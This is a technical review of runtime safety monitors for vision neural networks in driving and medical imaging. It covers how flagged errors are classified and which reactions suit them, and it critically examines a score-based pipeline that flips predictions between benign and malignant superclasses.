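# How a safety system should react once a vision prediction has been flagged as unreliable: identifying the error and choosing the response

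## What a flag says, and the kinds of error behind it

Runtime safety monitoring means checking a machine-learning model's outputs while the system that uses it is running, to minimise the harm from wrong outputs. Much of the work concerns vision. Cars, drones and taxiing aircraft use deep neural networks, trained on large sets of labelled images, to turn camera pixels into statements such as "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead". For many of these tasks no simpler method works, but the networks make mistakes that testing cannot rule out beforehand. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of the field by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), gives four reasons: a network learns from examples and has no written specification, nobody can easily trace how it produces an output, the range of possible images is too large to test, and a network can assign high confidence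 to a wrong output.

The usual remedy is a safety monitor, a component that checks another component's output while the system runs and can trigger a protective action. It contains an error detector, a trained model or hand-written rule that identifies predictions that are probably wrong. When the detector identifies one, the monitor raises a flag, which in most designs is a single yes-or-no signal.

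A yes-or-no flag does not distinguish between errors that need different responses, or between an error and a false alarm. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h past a row of parked vans. Its object detector, the network that draws labelled boxes around things in the camera image, returns only one faint box in the lane ahead, and the monitor flags the frame. If the detector has missed a pedestrian stepping out between two vans (a missed object), the car should brake at once. If the faint box is only a shadow (a phantom object), hard braking gains nothing and risks a collision from behind. If dirt on the lens has blurred part of the picture, one burst of braking will not help, because the next frame will have the same blur; the car needs a clean lens or another sensor, and should drive more slowly until it has one. If the output was right, the flag is a false alarm, and the car should carry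 on as it would have without it.

A reaction policy is the rule that maps a flag, along with any diagnosis, to one of a fairly small set of reactions. The system can try to correct the prediction. It can also carry out a fallback, an action such as slowing down that it takes by itself when normal operation is no longer trustworthy. For an automated vehicle, a fallback often ends in a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that the vehicle tries to reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The system can also involve a person, either through a handover, which gives control of the vehicle to someone on board, or through deferral, which passes a single decision to someone such as a remote operator or doctor while the system keeps the rest of the task.

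Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, tie the choice to the level of automation: an alert can trigger a minimum risk manoeuvre at Level 4, where the car must cope without a driver, and a handover at Level 3, where a person on board must be ready to take over. All of these reactions have drawbacks when the flag was a false alarm. Much of the loss is in availability, the share of time or cases in which the system does its normal job instead of taking a protective action.

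### How flags arise

Yatbaz and colleagues group monitoring methods for driving into four families, which rely on the model's confidence, an estimate of its current performance, inconsistencies between outputs, or past experience of similar conditions. Many designs combine these approaches.

Confidence is the signal that takes the least computation. A classifier gives each class a score, scaled so that the scores add up to one, and a low top score is a reason to suspect the prediction. But scaling does not turn the scores into real probabilities, and Ferreira and colleagues note that they are often overconfident. One remedy is to run the same network many times, with a random part of it switched off on each run, and measure how much the answers vary. Another is to run several different networks and count the disagreements. Both multiply the computing time and may be too slow for a moving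 vehicle.

Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, combined several such signals and measured how much they helped. Their image monitor computes five numbers for each prediction: two from the class scores, two from agreement with other networks, and one from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images and tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. A small decision-tree model then accepts or rejects the prediction. Agreement with a panel of other networks had almost half the weight in that decision, and the autoencoder had 9%. For one classifier working on food photographs, the monitor cut the share of predictions that were wrong but still accepted from 16.7% to 3.3%. It caught nearly all the errors on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, but only a few on flowers and facial expressions.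 Adding the monitor made classification take about five times as long.

A monitor can also compare the camera's output with an independent source. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can show whether the surfaces in a labelled image lie where they should, and a second camera can reveal an object that the detector missed in the first camera's image. These comparisons work for geometry, but a laser return does little to establish what a traffic sign means. Yatbaz and colleagues add that the method assumes that enough outputs are correct to expose the wrong one, which will not always be true.

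Video lets a system check detections across frames. Real objects do not vanish and reappear, so a detection box that disappears for a frame and then returns is suspicious. A box whose size is impossible for its position in the image is also suspicious. Missed objects are harder to catch, because an object the detector never reported has no box to check. *TRIM* (2026), a monitor for lidar-based detectors, addresses this by following the detector's internal activity from frame to frame. On nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, it separated failures from normal operation better than an otherwise matched single-frame monitor.

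Some monitors target one kind of error. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained one to predict whether a detector has missed a person. It compares the detector's internal features with those of a large general-purpose vision model for the same image, and raises a flag when the angle between them is wide. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of people detected in the images the monitor accepted rose from 64.3% to 84.5%, which still left roughly 15% undetected. A flag from this monitor helps identify the error, since it means the detector has probably missed somebody, but it doesn't give the person's location, so the car can't use it to steer around them.

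### Why flags miss errors and hit correct outputs

Much of the trouble with flags comes from treating unfamiliar input and wrong output as the same thing. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption by simulating a perfect novelty detector, one that rejects every image from outside the training distribution and accepts every image from inside it. They then counted how many of the classifier's errors it would catch. Even when the unfamiliar images showed classes the network had never learned, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in the median case, because the network had made those errors on familiar images. The detector did worse when the images were unfamiliar because of altered lighting, blur or deliberate attacks.

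The opposite mistake was common too. One of their classifiers labeled 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR10 images correctly, and still labeled 80.4% correctly at a brightness factor of two. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images as unfamiliar would discard about four correct predictions for each error it caught.

The person-detection results support the same conclusion. Zimmermann and colleagues ran three established novelty methods on the detector's features, and each barely raised the share of people found, from 64.3% to between 65.1% and 65.5%. Their own monitor did better, apparently because it had learned from examples of actual misses. But this advantage generalised poorly. Across six sets of unusual images, ranging from tattoos to bad weather, the monitor averaged 34.2%, against 32.8% for a simple nearest-neighbour method.

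*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates these ideas by dividing monitors into three types according to what they check: whether the system is inside the operating conditions its designers specified, whether the input resembles the training data, and whether this model is likely to be wrong. The paper's test case is a network that finds the runway during landing. The network may well find the runway in fog beyond its specified limit, but may fail to find it on a clear day. The paper calls an input that could cause a failure a "data threat", and stresses that many threats don't cause one.

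An operating-conditions monitor usually flags something that will last, such as fog, so waiting for the next frame is unlikely to help. A flag on one odd prediction, however, may clear within a tenth of a second.

Even a well-targeted detector produces a score that needs a threshold, and moving the threshold to miss fewer errors causes more false alarms. No threshold eliminates both when the scores for right and wrong predictions overlap, as they usually do in these experiments. The system's response to a flag therefore has to allow for the possibility that the prediction was correct.

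### Sorting errors by cause

*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) traces errors in highly automated driving to latent weaknesses in the network, such as lower accuracy in Asian cities after training on European-looking ones. When a particular input triggers a weakness, the network may miss an object, detect an object that isn't there, get an object's size or position wrong, or respond too late. The error may then lead to a failure of the whole vehicle, such as needless braking, or it may have no further effect.

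Ferreira and colleagues group the triggering inputs by the kinds of methods that can detect or mitigate them, so their scheme is the most useful one for choosing a reaction.

Even the best networks make errors on some ordinary images that closely resemble their training data. These images contain no defect to repair and nothing unusual for a novelty detector to pick up.

An unknown object belongs to none of the classes the network has learned. In the survey's example, a dog crosses the road, but the network was trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with no class for dogs. Every label available to the network is wrong, so denoising the image would make the dog clearer but still produce a wrong label. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the reaction must not depend on getting a better prediction.

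Degraded images show familiar things unclearly, a problem known technically as covariate shift. The cause may be in the camera, such as dead pixels, or outside it, such as fog, snow or darkness. This is the kind of error that repair has a realistic chance of fixing, and the system can sometimes use a backup sensor instead. How well either works depends on how much of the image is lost.

Known objects can also appear in unfamiliar forms, which the survey calls a semantic shift. For example, a pedestrian detector trained on summer footage may encounter people in winter coats, or a lorry may be lying on its side across the road. The image is clear and the correct class is one the system already has, but neither denoising nor a backup sensor solves the problem. Looking for features that stay constant, such as faces instead of whole bodies, might solve it, though that idea comes from research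 on detectors, not monitors.

In a deliberate attack, somebody alters the image or the scene so that the network fails with high confidence, for example by painting black lines on a road so that the network takes them for a lane. Such attacks are hard to monitor because the monitor can't rely on low confidence, the warning sign that is easiest to obtain. Ferreira and colleagues expect attacks to fool generic monitors and recommend monitors dedicated to detecting them.

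These groups overlap, and the survey acknowledges that one could treat unfamiliar form as a special case of degradation. A stop sign half hidden by snow could belong to either group. The distinction matters for choosing a response, because image repair might recover the sign if falling snow is hiding it, but not if the snow is stuck to the metal.

### Sorting errors by direction and consequence

The cause of an error affects which repair might work, but it reveals little about whether the car is in danger of doing too much or too little, because the same smear of dirt can hide a cyclist in one frame and look like one in the next. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) instead sorts errors by whether they overstate or understate the risk. Type I errors overstate it, and include phantom objects and real objects reported as closer or slower than they are. Type II errors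 understate it, and include missed objects and real objects reported as farther away or faster than they are. The labels come from statistics, where a Type I error wrongly rejects a default assumption and a Type II error wrongly keeps it. Here the default assumption is "no danger".

The same paper supplies a definition of consequence. An error counts as safety-relevant exactly when it alters what the planner decides about safety: either the vehicle makes an emergency manoeuvre that it did not need, or it omits one that it did need. For a car following another car, the understated kind has a simple test:

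perceived distance > required safe distance > real distance

Suppose the required distance is 60 metres and the real gap is 50. If the system reports 55 metres, it is wrong by 5 metres, but the car still brakes because 55 is below the required distance. If it reports 65, the planner treats a dangerous gap as a safe one, so the error is safety-relevant. A vehicle the detector missed entirely counts as infinitely far away.

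Even a safety-relevant error needs a matching traffic situation before anyone gets hurt. Oboril and colleagues therefore estimate the collision rate λ as

λ = λ₁ × p₁ + λ₂ × p₂

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates of Type I and Type II errors, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of being in a situation where an error of that type leads to a collision. From 150 hours of drone recordings above German motorways they worked out that a missed vehicle could cause a collision in about 20% of driving time. To reach one severe collision per 100,000 hours, roughly the human record by their figures, a car could afford one severe miss per 20,000 hours.

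Phantoms mattered much less on those roads. At 130 km/h, a phantom that caused emergency braking for a full second would lead to a severe collision only if the car behind was within 20 metres. These numbers apply to lane following on a motorway and are based on how humans drive. The model also treats each frame as a separate event, even when one miss lasts for many frames. Phantoms would probably matter more in dense city traffic.

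Many errors fail the relevance test. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a network labeling a tree as a street lamp, which doesn't change where the car should go. In medicine, confusing two kinds of harmless mole matters little, whereas calling a melanoma harmless can be fatal. A common way to separate such errors is by superclass, a group of classes that share a practical meaning, such as all malignant lesions. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) calls errors within a superclass human-like and errors across superclasses non-human. It tells them apart with an error type classifier, a second model that predicts which kind of error a flagged prediction contains.

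A system can sometimes work out the consequence of an error, unlike its cause, without knowing what is really there. If the flag concerns a reported object, the planner can compute its decision with and without that object. If the two decisions agree, the system can deal with the flag later. This check does not work for a missed object, because the planner does not know what to add or where to put it. Missed objects, the errors that matter most on the motorway, are therefore the ones whose consequences are hardest to check at the time.

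The table below shows which reactions each kind of error permits and which it rules out. The entries on unknown objects, degraded images, unfamiliar forms and attacks are largely based on the survey; the others follow from the definitions above.

| What is behind the flag | Reactions that can work | Reactions that fail or do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error on familiar data | Second model or sensor; a broader label ("vehicle" for "car or truck"); fallback | Denoising, since the image is sound |
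| Unknown object | Treating it as an obstacle without a name; fallback; deferral to a person | Denoising, or any search for a better label from the same model |
| Degraded image, camera fault | Backup sensor; new camera settings; filling in damaged patches | Waiting for the next frame from the same camera |
| Degraded image, weather or light | Removing haze or correcting exposure; lower speed | A backup camera with the same view through the same fog |
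| Known object in unfamiliar form | Searching for stable features; fallback; deferral | Denoising; backup sensor |
| Deliberate attack | Dedicated attack detector; excluding the class that the attack produced | Trusting the model's confidence or a generic monitor |
| Missed object, any cause | Braking or slowing; a second sensor | Correcting the label, since there is none |
| Phantom object, any cause | Checking with a second sensor; easing off gently | Emergency braking with a car close behind |
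| False alarm | Carrying on | Changing the prediction; stopping |

The last three rows overlap with the others, which causes most of the difficulty. For example, a system that has correctly identified fog still has to decide whether the fog is hiding something. The table also shows that slowing down is popular because it is seldom ruled out, even though it is rarely the best response in a row.

### Categories learned from failures

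Experts wrote the schemes above before seeing how any particular system fails. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, instead derive the categories from the system's own record. They first take the video around each failure and keep only the frames in which something changes. A vision-language model, which accepts images and produces text, then writes an explanation of what went wrong. Finally, a language model groups the explanations into named categories, repeats the grouping under several differently worded instructions and merges the results. It assigns each failure to a category, or to a separate list of possible new kinds if none fits.

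The method recovered all eight failure types in a set of kitchen-robot failures that experts had already sorted. Its explanations of individual failures were less reliable, matching the experts' reasons in 76% of simulated cases and 57% of real ones, as judged by another language model.

Two further sets had no expert labels. The method produced groups from 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses, such as rear-end collisions, right-of-way violations and failures in poor visibility. These resemble the categories that US traffic-safety researchers use. The groups it produced from an indoor robot's collisions were more specific and included thin protruding objects, blank walls, gaps that were too narrow, and glass doors. Earlier researchers had identified the glass-door problem by hand.

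The categories then helped raise flags. Gupta and colleagues gave a vision-language model the list of known failure types and asked it to watch driving videos for danger. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real dangers caught with the share of warnings that were justified, was 71.4%, compared with 54.1% for the same model without the list. Its warnings came an average of 610 milliseconds ahead instead of 473, a difference of about two metres of travel at 50 km/h.

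In one demonstration, the indoor robot was heading for a glass door that its normal controller had mistaken for open space. The monitor matched the scene to a known failure type and switched to a geometry-based planner, which avoided the door. The demonstration covers every step from flag to diagnosis to reaction, but a single scenario is weak evidence that the approach works.

Learned categories can describe a problem more specifically, such as a robot repeatedly hitting glass doors, than a general label like "known object in unfamiliar form". But Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single correct set of categories and that the models can produce plausible but false explanations. The dashcam groups are also limited because humans were driving. "Rear-end collision" describes how a trip ended, which could result from a missed object, a wrong distance or tailgating, and choosing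 a reaction requires knowing which one occurred.

### Where most studies stop

Ferreira and colleagues observe that most monitoring studies end with a basic flag and do not investigate what the system should do next. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates similarly complain that most current approaches stop at diagnosis. A likely reason is that error detectors are easier to test. Researchers can score a detector on a folder of labelled images, whereas testing a reaction requires a vehicle or simulator and a definition of harm.

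This has begun to change, mostly in robotics. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) states, "Detection alone cannot prevent harm", and treats monitoring, permission to carry out a command, and recovery or human takeover as separate stages. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) likewise makes choosing a response a separate step between noticing a problem and acting on it. In driving, *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) connects two perception monitors directly to the functions that reconfigure the vehicle's software or start a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

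Few studies have yet measured the full sequence. *RoboMonitor* (2026) tested a robot packing reels in 40 real trials, with a monitor that checked for failures and triggered ready-made recovery routines. The monitor flagged 15 of the 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of those 15, with no needless recoveries. Of the five unrecovered failures, the monitor missed three and the recovery routine failed on two, so the steps after the flag accounted for nearly as many of them as missed flags did.

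That robot had a single task, with recovery routines prepared in advance. The right response varies more on a road, as *AutoAgent0* (2026) found when it added a recovery layer to a driving model. In one test with a "road-image wall", the original model drove into the obstacle, while the extended system detected it, waited, and moved on once the way was clear. Other blockages required a manoeuvre. A policy that manoeuvres whenever the car stops making progress does not distinguish these blockages from ones where the car should wait.

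## Inferring the error type from the model's output and correcting the answer

A system can try to identify the type of error without gathering new information, by re-examining the class scores behind the flagged prediction. The pattern of scores may differ between harmless and dangerous mix-ups. For example, the two highest scores might belong to two terrier breeds in a harmless mix-up and to a mole and a melanoma in a dangerous one.

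Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates built a complete correction system on this idea. The system flags a prediction, infers the type of error from the scores and, when the error looks dangerous, replaces the answer without human review. The original network needs no retraining. They also published detailed error counts, so readers can check whether the replacements made the answers safer.

### Two small classifiers and a rule

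The base classifier is a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network. For each image x it returns a predicted class and a list p of scores, one per class. The authors used three tasks:

- **Pets:** 37 breeds, in two superclasses, cats (12 breeds) and dogs (25). The network learned from about 7,400 photographs, and the authors tested it on 18,500 others from the web.
- **Skin lesions:** seven diagnoses from ISIC 2018, a public collection of magnified skin photographs. Melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis form the malignant superclass, and ordinary moles and three other conditions form the benign one.
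- **Prostate tissue:** microscope images from SICAPv2, which show either non-cancerous tissue or cancer of Gleason grade 3, 4 or 5, in order of severity. The three grades form the malignant superclass.

The error detector, D(x), takes the list of scores and returns 1 if the prediction is probably wrong and 0 if it is probably right. It has no access to the image. It consists of gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees in which each new tree is fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. The detector is trained on the base classifier's predictions for the classifier's own training images, each marked as correct or wrong.

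When D(x) = 1, the same scores go to the error type classifier, T(x), another set of boosted trees, which is trained only on the training images that the base classifier got wrong. It returns 0 for a human-like, or mild, error (within a superclass) and 1 for a non-human, or severe, error (across superclasses).

The system keeps the original answer if D(x) = 0, and also if D(x) = 1 and T(x) = 0. The authors' reason for leaving suspected mild errors alone is that the model's second guess might be worse than its first. Only when both classifiers return 1 does the system apply the superclass flip:

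final answer = argmax p(c), over all classes c in S_alt

Here S_alt is the superclass opposite to the original prediction, and "argmax" means the class with the highest score. Suppose the base classifier gives a lesion 0.46 for mole, 0.38 for melanoma, 0.08 for benign keratosis and little for anything else. If the detector flags this prediction and the error type classifier returns 1, the answer changes from mole to melanoma, the top-scoring malignant class. The same rule can also change a prediction of melanoma to mole. The new class needs no minimum score, so melanoma would replace mole even at 0.03 if the other malignant classes scored lower.

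The two extra classifiers and the rule take 0.1 milliseconds per image, which adds less than 2% to the running time, so they are fast enough to use even in a vehicle.

### How well the parts worked

The table gives the results for both classifiers and for the whole pipeline. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing, and always choosing the more common answer doesn't raise it much. Precision is the share of flags that marked real errors. The share of errors flagged is calculated from the published precision and F1 scores.

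| | Pets | ISIC 2018 | SICAPv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 18,500 | 1,512 | 2,122 |
| Error detector, precision | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Error detector, share of errors flagged | 28% | 39% | 9% |
| Error detector, MCC | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Error type classifier, MCC | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Severe errors, before and after | 1,843 → 1,702 | 220 → 145 | 191 → 167 |
| Mild errors, before and after | 2,437 → 2,435 | 94 → 105 | 479 → 487 |
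| Exact class correct | 76.9% → 77.6% | 79.2% → 83.5% | 68.4% → 69.2% |
| Superclass correct | 90.0% → 90.8% | 85.5% → 90.4% | 91.0% → 92.1% |

Severe errors fell on all three tasks, by 7.7% for pets, 34.1% for skin lesions and 12.6% for prostate tissue. The detector was the weak part of the system. On the skin images, its scores imply that it raised about 182 flags, 121 on real errors and 61 on correct predictions, and that it missed another 193 errors. On the prostate images, it flagged roughly 62 errors and 65 correct predictions. A detector that never raised a flag would have been right slightly more often on the prostate images, 68.43% of the time compared with 68.28%.

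Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates chose a detector that flags sparingly, because each false alarm may lead the system to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. They compared it with a simple rule that flags any prediction whose top score is below the average. The simple rule found many more errors, about 72% of them on the skin images, but more than half of its flags were false alarms. On the skin and pet images, the trained detector caught far fewer errors than the rule but had clearly better precision. The tradeoff was poor on the prostate images, where precision rose only from 0.48 to 0.49 while the share of errors flagged fell from about 54% to 9%.

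### Which severe errors disappeared

A severe error on a medical image can go in two directions. The model can miss a malignancy by labelling it benign, or it can label something benign as malignant, which doctors sometimes call an overcall. The pipeline's headline figures add the two together. The authors' own breakdown separates them, and shows a similar split for cats and dogs:

| Severe error | Before | After |
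|---|---|---|
| Pets: cat labelled as a dog | 848 | 705 |
| Pets: dog labelled as a cat | 995 | 997 |
| ISIC 2018: overcall | 153 | 75 |
| ISIC 2018: missed malignancy | 67 | 70 |
| SICAPv2: overcall | 55 | 52 |
| SICAPv2: missed malignancy | 136 | 115 |

For skin lesions, the reported gain of 64 additional correct diagnoses came entirely from benign lesions that the model had first labelled malignant. The number of mislabelled malignant lesions was 97 both before and after correction. Within that total, missed malignancies rose by three and confusions between types of malignancy fell by three. A flip always crosses between the benign and malignant superclasses, so at least three malignant lesions that had the wrong malignant label must have ended up with a benign one, which turned a mild error into the most dangerous kind.

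Whether this counts as safer depends on how the two errors compare. Let one missed malignancy do as much harm as w overcalls. The pipeline removed 78 overcalls and added three misses, so the net change in harm is

3w − 78

which is zero when w = 26. If a missed malignancy is more than 26 times as bad as an overcall, the pipeline did net harm on this test. A doctor who would remove any lesion with more than a 1-in-27 chance of being malignant is already applying a ratio of that size, by the cost rule that a later section sets out. For melanoma that is hardly an extreme position. For the slower-growing cancers in the same superclass, 26 to 1 may be too high, and overcalls have real costs of their own, including needless surgery and anxiety.

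The break-even figure of 26 is uncertain because it rests on only three extra missed lesions. With one extra miss it would have been 78, and with six it would have been 13. A different random test sample could easily have shown a small fall in misses instead of a small rise. The counts do support the conclusion that the pipeline made the skin classifier much less prone to overcalls, but they give no sign that it became better at finding cancer.

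The prostate tissue results are better evidence for the safety claim. The pipeline reduced the number of image patches with missed cancer from 136 to 115 and also slightly reduced overcalls, so it helped regardless of how much weight missed cancers get relative to overcalls. Of the net 21 patches no longer missed, 13 got the right grade and eight got a wrong one. A patient's sample yields many patches, so the number of patients whose cancer was no longer missed could be far smaller than 21.

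The paper interprets the rise in mild errors on both medical sets as a good sign. It argues that the pipeline caught cancers that the base classifier had labelled benign and, when it could not find the exact type, at least moved them to another malignant class. This explanation fits the prostate figures but not the skin figures, where mild errors fell from 30 to 27 among malignant lesions and rose from 64 to 78 among benign ones, which account for the entire increase.

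The flip rule does not determine which direction will improve. The error type classifier learns to separate severe errors from mild ones, and nothing in that training makes it treat a missed melanoma as worse than an overcall. About four in five lesions in the ISIC test data are benign, so a flip from malignant to benign is more likely to be right, which probably explains much of the pattern. Allowing flips only from benign to malignant could not add any missed malignancies, but it would leave overcalls uncorrected, and correcting them provided nearly all the benefit on skin lesions.

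### Simpler ways to move the same errors

Part of the gain on skin lesions may not require error typing. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates also trained the same network to choose only between benign and malignant. It was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the original seven-class model and 90.4% for the full pipeline. The two-way classifier therefore achieved about four-fifths of the pipeline's improvement in superclass accuracy, but unlike the pipeline, it doesn't give a specific diagnosis.

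The same two researchers have also tried penalising the two directions differently. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Learning*, retrained the base classifier with a loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce, that depends on the type of mistake:

loss = M(true class, predicted class) × ordinary loss

The multiplier M is 1 for a confusion within a superclass, 5 for an overcall and 20 for a missed malignancy. On ISIC 2018, missed malignancies fell from 121 to 56 compared with a standard training method, while overcalls rose from 176 to 252. This trade-off is the opposite of the flip's. Having 65 fewer misses and 76 more overcalls is worthwhile if a missed malignancy counts for more than about 1.2 overcalls.

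The improvement looks large partly because the comparison model was poor, missing 39% of malignant lesions. The base classifier in the flip experiment missed only 67 malignant lesions before any correction, although the two test samples may not have been identical. The penalties also need careful setting. With M set to 20 for misses and 1 for overcalls, the network missed just 3.6% of malignancies, but it did so by labelling most lesions malignant. This method also requires retraining the network, which the flip avoids.

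Changing the decision threshold can reduce the number of malignant lesions missed. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) asked ten skin-cancer experts how likely a lesion must be to be malignant before they would remove it. They then applied each expert's threshold to the scores of an ordinary classifier, on an ISIC test set with 307 malignant lesions. The default policy, which removed a lesion when the malignant classes' combined score exceeded 0.5, removed 78.2% of the malignant lesions. The experts' thresholds raised this to 88.9% on average, but also removed more benign lesions. A model trained on a table of rewards and penalties removed 88.0% of the malignant lesions.

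The threshold uses the same scores as the flip and needs neither an error detector nor an error type classifier. Setting it also requires someone to decide in advance which mistake is worse. It is therefore the natural baseline when confusing two superclasses is much worse in one direction than in the other. To justify its extra components, the flip would have to miss fewer malignancies than the threshold, and the published skin lesion counts give no reason to expect that it would.

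### Limits of learning from scores

Some of the detector's weakness probably comes from its training data, which consists of the base classifier's outputs on the same images the classifier was trained on. Because the classifier has been fitted to those images, it makes fewer mistakes on them than on new ones, and its scores are usually more confident. The detector learns to recognise errors from these outputs, but it is then used on new images, where the scores follow a different pattern.

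The problem is worse for the error type classifier, which learns only from errors. The better the base classifier fits its training images, the fewer errors there are to learn from. A common remedy is to split the training images into, say, five parts, train a temporary base model on four of them, record its outputs on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. Both small classifiers would then learn from mistakes on images that the temporary models had not seen in training. This would require five extra training runs, done once before deployment.

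The error type classifier also has no category for a correct prediction, so it must label each of the detector's false alarms "mild" or "severe". A "mild" label does no harm because the system keeps the answer, but a "severe" label makes the system replace a correct answer with one from the wrong superclass, which is itself a severe error. This is a central risk of the design, because there is one false alarm for every two real errors on the skin images and about one for every real error on the prostate images. A third category, "probably correct after all", would give the classifier a chance to undo the detector's mistakes.

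Using only the scores limits both classifiers in another way. If the base classifier gives "mole" a score of 0.99 because of a misleading feature of the photograph, the scores may look identical to those of a correct and easy case. Better training can't recover information that the scores don't contain. *DECIDER* (Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024) adds outside knowledge. It uses a language model to list the visual attributes that should matter for a task, then a vision-language model to build a second version of the classifier that relies on those attributes. It treats a disagreement between the two versions as a probable failure.

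Subramanyam and colleagues report higher MCC than earlier methods across several causes of failure, including misleading correlations, unbalanced classes and corrupted images. They can also remove attributes one at a time to find which one explains the disagreement. This gives an engineer a specific problem to fix, such as a classifier's reliance on the background, whereas a label of "severe" does not. However, the method requires running much larger models and does not determine which answer should replace the suspect one.

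#### Why prostate errors are easier to sort

The error type classifier did best on the prostate images, with an accuracy of 91.94% and an MCC of 0.84. Much of that success comes from SICAPv2 having only one benign class. If the base classifier wrongly labels a patch non-cancerous, the patch must contain cancer, so the error is severe by definition.

A simple rule that needs no training classifies an error as severe if the prediction was "non-cancerous" and as mild otherwise. Of the base classifier's 670 errors, the rule correctly classifies the 136 wrong "non-cancerous" labels as severe and the 479 confusions between cancer grades as mild. It fails only on the 55 non-cancerous cases labelled as cancer, so its accuracy is 91.8%. The trained classifier's accuracy is almost the same, at 91.94%, but the two numbers are not strictly comparable because the trained classifier's score seems to cover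 only the 62 or so errors that the detector had caught.

The skin result is more impressive. Both superclasses contain several classes, and a wrong "benign" label was a mild error in 64 cases and a severe one in 67, so that label alone is almost no help in identifying the error type. The error type classifier still reached 88.43%, compared with about 70% for calling every error severe. This suggests that the scores contain useful information about the type of error, at least for errors already detected.

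The signal was weak for pets, with an MCC of 0.26. This may be partly because the test photographs came from the web, while the training photographs came from a curated collection. If so, the signal could also be weak in vehicles and robots, which regularly meet conditions that their training images did not include.

The method also needs exactly two superclasses and an existing prediction to flip. With three or more, such as "person", "vehicle" and "background" in a driving system, a superclass has no single opposite, and the system would need another rule to choose among the others. The method cannot correct missed objects, which have no label to replace and often no scores to examine. The pipeline is therefore better suited to tasks in which every input gets exactly one label, such as classifying a cropped image of a lesion or a traffic sign, than to finding objects in a street scene.

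### Are severe errors "non-human"?

The names "human-like" and "non-human" suggest that the pipeline removes mistakes that people would not make. The idea comes from *The Relevance of Non-Human Errors in Machine Learning*, a 2022 workshop paper by Baeza-Yates and Estévez-Almenzar. *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios* (Estévez Almenzar, 2025) restates its argument that errors no person would make are harder to foresee, explain or control than human mistakes, which people have long experience of and know roughly how to guard against. On this view, designers should deal with non-human errors before they try to raise overall accuracy.

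The original definition compares a machine and a human on the same question. For a yes-or-no question, let A be the cases where the correct answer is yes, M the cases where the machine answers yes, and H the cases where the human does. The non-human errors are then

(M and not H and not A) or (not M and H and A)

In words, the machine is wrong and the human is right. Nobody can apply this definition without knowing how a person would have answered.

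The 2022 paper's demonstration took a shortcut. It ran an image classifier on the same Oxford collection of pet photographs that was later used to train the base classifier, and used official lists of cat and dog breeds to sort the mistakes. The paper assumed that no person would mistake a cat for a dog, and counted every such confusion as non-human. The classifier made 241 errors on about 3,300 images, and eight of them confused the two species. One was a Chihuahua labelled as an Abyssinian cat with 46% confidence.

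The assumption is reasonable for clear photographs of pets. It looks less secure in the later experiment, where the network confused one species with another in 43% of its errors, up from 3%. That experiment used a different network and photographs from the web, some of which may be hard for people too. Sorting errors by species alone can't separate those photographs from the ones that only a machine would get wrong.

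The assumption fails on skin lesions. Barata and colleagues had 89 dermatologists diagnose images from the ISIC test set. Without help from a model, they identified 62.4% of the melanomas, almost the same as the 61.4% that an ordinary classifier found. They chose to remove the lesion in only 70.1% of melanoma cases. Failing to recognise a melanoma is a common human error, but the pipeline's definition counts it as non-human whenever the wrong label is benign.

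Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates acknowledge that people make some of these errors, but argue that the method still works because its target is harm. That is a fair defence, but it means that the categories describe consequences and should be judged by how well they do so. By that standard, the method sometimes calls an error "mild" when it is not. Barata and colleagues list excision as the best treatment for melanoma and local therapy for actinic keratosis. If a system labels a melanoma as actinic keratosis, the pipeline counts the error as mild because both are in the malignant superclass, but a doctor who acted on that label would choose the wrong treatment.

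Two recent studies measured how much human and machine errors overlap. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used recorded answers from people and networks naming everyday objects in images distorted by, for example, blur, noise or low contrast. They ranked the distortions by how much each reduced human accuracy and left out images so degraded that people could only guess. They then measured whether people and networks failed on the same images and, when both failed, whether they gave the same wrong answer.

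No network agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another, which supports the idea that machines make some errors that people do not. But the overlap depended on the network and the difficulty of the image. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 made fairly human-like errors under mild distortion. Under heavy distortion, their agreement with people fell close to zero for some kinds of image, and vision transformers, a newer family, came closer to human behaviour. A fixed table of superclasses does not account for either factor. It puts a confusion between two breeds of dog in the human-like group however distorted the image is and whichever network made the mistake.

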